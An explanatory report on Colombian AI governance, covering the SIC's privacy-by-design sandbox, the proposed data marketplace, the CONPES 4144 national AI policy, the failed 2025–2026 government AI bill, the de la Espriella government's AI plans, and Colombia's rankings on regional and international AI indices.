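The SIC could accept one, several or all of the proposals, depending partly on how much they mattered for the processing of personal data. Applying was free, and the sandbox was to run for an initial period of one year. The SIC offered specialised advice on data protection law and monitoring.

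The conditions made it possible to correct a system while it was still easy to change, but they also excluded some of the systems with the most serious consequences. A welfare agency that wanted to rank households for a benefit would not have qualified, nor would a company whose model was already in use.

The principle tested in this sandbox went beyond Law 1581, so participating companies would accept an additional standard in return for advice, and no rule had to be relaxed. In *Innovation Sandbox in AI* (2021), its entry for an international privacy award, the SIC said it wanted to verify in practice how important it was to add the principle to Colombian regulation. It also cited its power under Law 1581 to recommend changes to the rules as technology develops, though that power does not allow it to change the law itself.

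The SIC submitted the award entry in mid-2021, less than a year after it published the draft. No project could have completed the initial year by then, so the entry is evidence of the sandbox's design and purpose but not of its results. Only later evidence from the participating projects could show whether the advice changed how companies built their systems.

In an August 2024 circular, the SIC described privacy by design and by default as a proactive measure that helps organisations demonstrate that they protect personal data. It added that developers who analyse data to train AI should apply mathematical techniques that prevent individuals from being identified. The sandbox may have contributed to this position, but the circular does not prove that the trial succeeded, because the SIC was already promoting the principle when it designed the sandbox.

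The sandbox's origins can be explained without the centre. The SIC presented it as a continuation of its own work on data and AI since 2019, which included helping to draft a document that the Ibero-American network of data protection authorities approved that June. The SIC's draft for comment, *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2020), cites CONPES 3975, but the centre did not control that policy and the SIC had no seat on the centre's strategic committee. Ruta N separately listed sandboxes, together with free trade zones, in a proposed programme for Medellín's economic development from 2020 to 2023, which had no stated connection with the SIC's project.

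### The data marketplace

In a data marketplace, organisations offer data to others on agreed terms, usually for a price. This differs from an open data portal, where a public body publishes data for anyone to use free. A farming cooperative might sell harvest records to an insurer, for example, or a transport company might sell passenger counts to a shop looking for a new site. If the records identified individuals, the seller would need a legal basis for sharing them.

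Such a market needs some way to price data. A harvest record may be worth a lot to an insurer and nothing to most other buyers, and a seller can copy it at almost no cost. The data valuation project that CAF had invited the centre to join was meant to compare methods in several Latin American countries. According to Ruta N, the project was still being prepared in November 2019, for funding in 2020.

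In its summary of 2020, Ruta N listed a data market only as a subject of the centre's work. The centre drafted guidelines under its 2021 agreement with the commerce ministry, which is the furthest stage that Ruta N is known to have reported. Guidelines can set out how suppliers and buyers should trade, but a working market also needs a platform, contracts and customers.

The centre probably never ran a marketplace for long, given how little staff and money it had left by 2023. A ministry or company could have used the guidelines to build one, but the guidelines alone are not evidence that anyone did.

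The centre was also on the team that prepared the national data infrastructure plan. Common formats and secure connections would help a marketplace, but a ministry can also use them to check a citizen's records with another public body without any sale of data. Progress on the infrastructure is therefore weak evidence of progress on the marketplace.

The national government continued work on the state's data infrastructure after the first centre lapsed. In July 2025 the DNP prepared preliminary guidance for public investment projects to strengthen it. A 2024 bill would have set rules for supplying, exchanging and using data through the infrastructure and for connecting public bodies' information systems, but Bonilla Prieto and colleagues list it among the bills that Congress shelved.

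In May 2019 Medellín and Ruta N signed an agreement to open up city data and encourage people to use them. It ran until the end of the year, with COP 400 million in cash from the city and COP 194 million in kind from Ruta N. It covered city data in general, and its stated purpose did not mention the centre, unlike those of Ruta N's agreements with iNNpulsa and MinTIC's fund.

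## National AI policy since 2022

CONPES 3975 and the centre's founding agreement both expired in 2022, and President Petro's government did not replace CONPES 3975 until February 2025. In the meantime, several parts of the government made AI policy in parallel. The national development plan and a digital strategy for 2023 to 2026 both promoted AI. In 2023 the Presidency, the DNP, MinTIC, the science ministry and the foreign ministry formed a joint working group on AI, but CONPES later noted that no legal instrument defined its remit or standing. A decree that year also changed a formal committee on the digital economy that the OECD had cited as one of Colombia's coordinating bodies.

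### The science ministry's roadmap

Minciencias, the science ministry that succeeded Colciencias, launched a roadmap for the development and use of AI in February 2024. The ministry used a "mission-oriented" method, in which officials first agree on a social challenge and then choose the research, projects and rules that might meet it. The roadmap covers five areas: ethics and governance; education, research and innovation; data and organisations; new industries; and privacy, cybersecurity and defence. It draws on CONPES 3975, the Ethics Framework and the recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD.

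Minciencias described the process as joint design by public bodies, companies and civil society. Its table of possible participants and what they might contribute includes indigenous authorities, councils of black communities, Roma groups, peasant communities, consumer organisations and artists, none of whom had a seat on the first centre's strategic committee. The table is not evidence that they took part. It also places civil society under "innovative and emerging industries", next to manufacturers, investors and the tax authority, and describes it in almost the same words as the financial sector. A separate table names the experts who gave feedback.

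The ministry also held regional dialogues on AI with 3,173 participants, just over half of them academics. Only 12.6 per cent rated their own knowledge of AI as high. When the organisers asked which AI systems people had used to solve local problems, participants most often answered that they did not know of any. CONPES acknowledged that surveys and dialogues of this kind had reached mainly educated people with internet access.

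### CONPES 4144: diagnosis, actions and money

CONPES approved the new national AI policy, CONPES 4144, on 14 February 2025. Eight bodies drafted it, compared with three in 2019, as the defence, labour, education, commerce and science ministries joined the DNP, MinTIC and the Presidency. The drafters held more than 15 technical meetings with 150 representatives of public bodies, companies, universities, international organisations and civil society, who made over 200 proposals.

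The policy has six lines of action, each of which answers one part of the diagnosis.

| Line of action | Main problem in the diagnosis | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | No formal structure for governing AI, and no means of checking whether anyone follows ethical principles | Clearer governance, better foresight, and ways to verify ethics in public and private AI |
| Data and infrastructure | 36.1% of households have no internet; only 111 public bodies use the state's data exchange platform | Better connections, more computing power, shared data standards |
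| Research and innovation | One AI patent application between 2019 and 2023 | More investment, and closer ties between universities and companies |
| Skills | Only a quarter of universities offer programmes specific to AI | AI in schools, specialist training, public understanding of the technology |
| Risks | No public policy devoted to the risks of AI | Monitoring of effects on security, jobs, privacy, intellectual property, health and the environment |
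| Use and adoption | 12% of companies used AI in 2020 | Technical support for public bodies, companies and regions |

The 2025 policy differs most clearly from the 2019 policy in its treatment of risk. Its diagnosis discusses fake videos, bias against women and transgender people, mental health, and the water and electricity that data centres consume, though much of its evidence comes from other countries. On environmental effects, CONPES admits that Colombia's statistics cannot separate the resources used for AI from those used by the rest of the economy.

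The figure for companies is also discouraging because it is the same as in the 2017 survey behind CONPES 3975. The surveys may not cover the same kinds of company, and both predate the spread of generative AI, but they provide no evidence that adoption rose in the first year of the old policy.

State bodies are to carry out 106 actions by 2030, at a total cost of COP 479,273 million, or about US$116 million at the exchange rate of early 2025. This is almost four times the nominal budget of CONPES 3975, although neither budget is purely for AI, and the new one includes internet connections. It is less than the COP 764,000 million that the state spent on contracts for AI-related professional services between 2020 and 2025.

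MinTIC and Minciencias lead the policy, and the DNP tracks its actions through a monitoring plan. This kind of monitoring can show that a ministry delivered a guideline on time, but not that officials use it. One piece of follow-up, the study of AI purchases for Colombia Compra Eficiente, is already public.

### The verdict on the 2019 policy

CONPES called its 2019 policy, CONPES 3975, a significant advance and the first in Colombia to recognise AI as a technology that speeds up digital transformation. It credited the policy with helping to create the conditions for adopting digital technology, but found that it had not dealt specifically with how Colombia should govern AI. The review of earlier policies counts 21 actions on AI and related technologies in the 2019 document but does not give the number that ministries completed, so the praise is hard to check.

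A government body assessed the Ethics Framework more harshly, noting that it predated the boom in generative AI and that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of its principles. This supports the framework's critics, who had objected that its tools were optional. The assessment carries some weight because it comes from within government, though the body was writing under a new president and needed to justify a new policy.

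The review also describes an AI expert mission of ten international specialists, which worked in 2021 and 2022 on a platform for AI skills, a policy laboratory on work and gender, and a plan for using AI in ecological development. CONPES 3975 had called for an expert council inside the Medellín centre, but the review does not connect the mission with the centre. Neither the review nor the diagnosis mentions either Medellín centre by name, and the list of abbreviations omits C4IR. These chapters mention the World Economic Forum as the publisher of reports on global risks and job skills.

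### Guidance for public bodies

The Ethics Framework had no legal force, but the Duque government wrote some of its ideas into stronger instruments. Decree 1263 of 2022 repeated several instructions from the 2021 presidential directive in the rules on digital government. Under the decree, public bodies should assess whether AI suits the task, analyse the risks, document their decisions from design to use, and train their staff.

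The Presidency later issued a guide for public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA*. Like the framework and unlike the decree, it is only guidance, but it is narrower than the framework because it addresses the state and not companies. An agency that launched a chatbot without analysing its risks would be ignoring the guide's advice and might also be failing to follow the decree. A private company that did the same would be subject to neither, only to general laws such as those on data protection and consumer rights, a gap that an AI law could have closed.

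### The government's AI bill

Members of Congress had proposed many AI laws before the government did. CONPES counted at least seven bills in the 2023–2024 legislative year. Some classified AI systems by risk, some relied on self-regulation and others covered particular uses. CONPES saw this variety as a sign that Colombia had not agreed on its priorities.

The government filed its own bill on 7 May 2025. According to the Congreso de Colombia, its authors were the science minister, Yesenia Olaya, and the MinTIC minister, Julián Molina, with a group of senators and representatives as co-authors. The government soon had to refile the text, as bill 43 in the Senate and 324 in the House. Universidad Externado's *Boletin Informativo LexTIC No.1* (2025) explains that, under a 1992 law, most bills survive into the next legislative year only if they have passed their first debate in one chamber.

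The title of the bill's May version, Minciencias' *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), included the goal of "ethical and responsible" development. The later bill's title, as given in Minciencias' plain-language guide *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025), adds "competitive and innovative". The guide presents the bill as a way to make AI adoption possible, with rules that adapt to the technology, manage risks and protect rights.

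The bill's main elements were a classification of AI systems by risk and an authority to supervise them. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia*, compared the classification to a traffic light. The best-known law of this type is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets stricter rules for high-risk systems in areas such as health, education and employment. It also requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Under such a law, software that sorts job applications is subject to stricter rules than a spam filter, even if both use the same technique.

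Regulators could already run sandboxes without the bill, because a 2020 law on entrepreneurship and a 2021 decree provided for supervised trials of new business models in regulated industries. The SIC's privacy sandbox had run only until 2022.

A rival proposal, bill 42, was before the same Senate committee. Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley número 42* (2025) describes it as a legal framework for the promotion, development and responsible use of AI. The bill's title lists promotion first, unlike that of the government's bill, which starts with regulation.

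### Objections and the bill's failure

President Petro sent Congress a message of urgency, which asks it to give a bill priority. The committees of both chambers received two reports recommending a first debate: Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025), dated 3 December, and a second *Informe de Ponencia Positiva* (2025), dated 4 December. The two reports suggest that the members in charge of the bill had not agreed on a single text.

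The technology industry's trade body asked Congress to shelve the bill. According to Lozano, it argued that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4 per cent of these use AI, presumably because it worried that new duties would discourage the rest. But these figures also suggest that the law would at first have affected few such companies, and a law that sorts systems by risk can leave simple uses almost alone. The industry's case for delay is stronger, since the European Union has postponed its own rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

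Outside experts and organisations also took part. In March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a coalition that works on AI regulation, sent both committees a joint submission, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026).

The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026, when the legal deadline passed without a debate or vote. It had not cleared its first stage, although two ministries supported it and the president had requested priority for it. In Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), the lawyer Sergio Michelsen explained that Congress cannot resume the bill where it stopped, so anyone who wants an AI law has to file a new text.

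Several people did so within weeks:

- **Bill 25 of 2026** repeats most of the government's text. It adds principles on local knowledge and free competition, according to Adolfo Gómez, another lawyer whom Semana consulted.
- **Bill 102 in the House** would cut red tape in public administration with the help of AI. Gaceta del Congreso's *Proyecto de Ley número 102 de 2026 Cámara* (2026) sets the goal of an "intelligent, interoperable and proactive" state.
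- **A proposal on AI at work** comes from the right-wing party Centro Democrático. Centro Democrático's *Armonización de la Inteligencia Artificial para el Trabajo* (2026) lists CONPES 3975 among its legal foundations, four years after that policy expired.

In early October 2026, Lozano counted two new AI bills in progress, one in each chamber. He complained that both dealt with risk and algorithmic discrimination but neglected the people who would lose their jobs to AI. Colombia still had no general AI law. Under the rule that ended the first filing, the new bills will lapse unless they pass a first debate by June 2027.

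### The government of 2026

President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026, and his government has talked about AI mainly as a source of growth and a way to shrink the state. On 2 September, the new MinTIC minister, Alexandra Falla Zerrate, presented a four-year plan at a technology congress in Cartagena. The plan shifts the focus from expanding internet connections to developing talent, AI and innovation, according to El País' *Gobierno presenta Plan TIC 2026-2030* (2026). In a speech later that month, she called for technology to be part of all economic policy, as reported in Grupo de Diarios América's *MinTIC pide acelerar adopción de la IA*.

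The president wants Colombia to be the first "AI-native" country in Latin America and intends to make AI a policy of state, meaning one designed to outlast a single government. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) reports that he named David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nu, as his main adviser on AI. Vélez will work without pay. Murcia (2026), in *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA*, lists a "smaller, efficient and modern" state among the aims. Vélez may know more about adopting AI than most officials, but he comes from an industry that an AI law could regulate.

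In late November the government published a draft guide by its procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente. El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) describes the guide as meant to bring AI into public contracting. This differs from the task in CONPES 4144, which asked the agency for guidelines on buying AI. An official who uses AI to compare bids for a road needs different rules from one who buys a medical prediction system.

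The new government's attitude to regulation is less clear. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a lawyer who thinks such a law could harm the industry, told Semana that he expected the government not to support the refiled bill in its present form. CONPES 4144 runs until 2030, so an administration that did not write it will carry out most of it.

The title of a 2026 Semana column, *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política*, sums up the wider complaint that Colombia has documents on AI but no policy. This is too severe a description of CONPES 4144, which assigns actions and a budget to state bodies, but it is a fair warning about announcements that include neither.

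### Colombia in Latin America

CONPES 4144 relies on four international indices from 2023 and 2024. These predate the policy, so they cannot measure its effects.

| Index | What it measures | Colombia's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media, 2023) | Investment, innovation and implementation | 48th of 62 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights, 2023) | Government, the technology sector, data and infrastructure | 53rd of 193 |
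| Latin American AI Index (Cenia, Chile's national AI centre, 2023) | Enabling conditions, research and adoption, governance | 5th of 12 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (2024) | Respect for human rights and ethical principles | 48th of 138 |

Colombia scores higher on AI governance than on technology. In the Latin American index it scored 73 out of 100 for governance but 35 for research and adoption, the lowest of the six countries that CONPES compares. Chile scored 74 for research and adoption, and Uruguay 76. The Oxford index shows a similar gap, with 75 for governance and 35 for the technology sector. CONPES attributes the good governance results mainly to older rules, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, so they are not strong evidence that Colombia's 2019 AI policy worked.

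Colombia scored 46 points for national strategy in the Latin American index, compared with 86 for Peru and 81 for Chile. This score depends partly on whether a strategy is in force, and Colombia's had expired. Colombia scored close to zero for public involvement in writing the strategy, while Chile scored 100 and Argentina 75. This low score is consistent with Camacho Gutiérrez's criticism of the consultations.

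Low investment partly explains the weakness in research. CONPES puts the Colombian government's investment in AI at US$36.3 million in 2023, compared with more than US$100 million each in Brazil and Argentina. Private investment in 2022 was US$35 million in Colombia, US$769 million in Brazil, which has a much larger economy, and US$80 million in Chile, whose economy is not much larger than Colombia's.

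There is little sign that another country has copied a Colombian AI policy instrument. The Medellín centre's 2019 agreement with Costa Rica provided for support and joint projects, not the adoption of a Colombian text. According to CONPES, Colombia instead adopted principles from the OECD and UNESCO, and its drafters took advice on governance from CAF. They also looked to Japan and Estonia, where companies can exchange data with the state through X-Road. Colombia uses X-Road only between public bodies.
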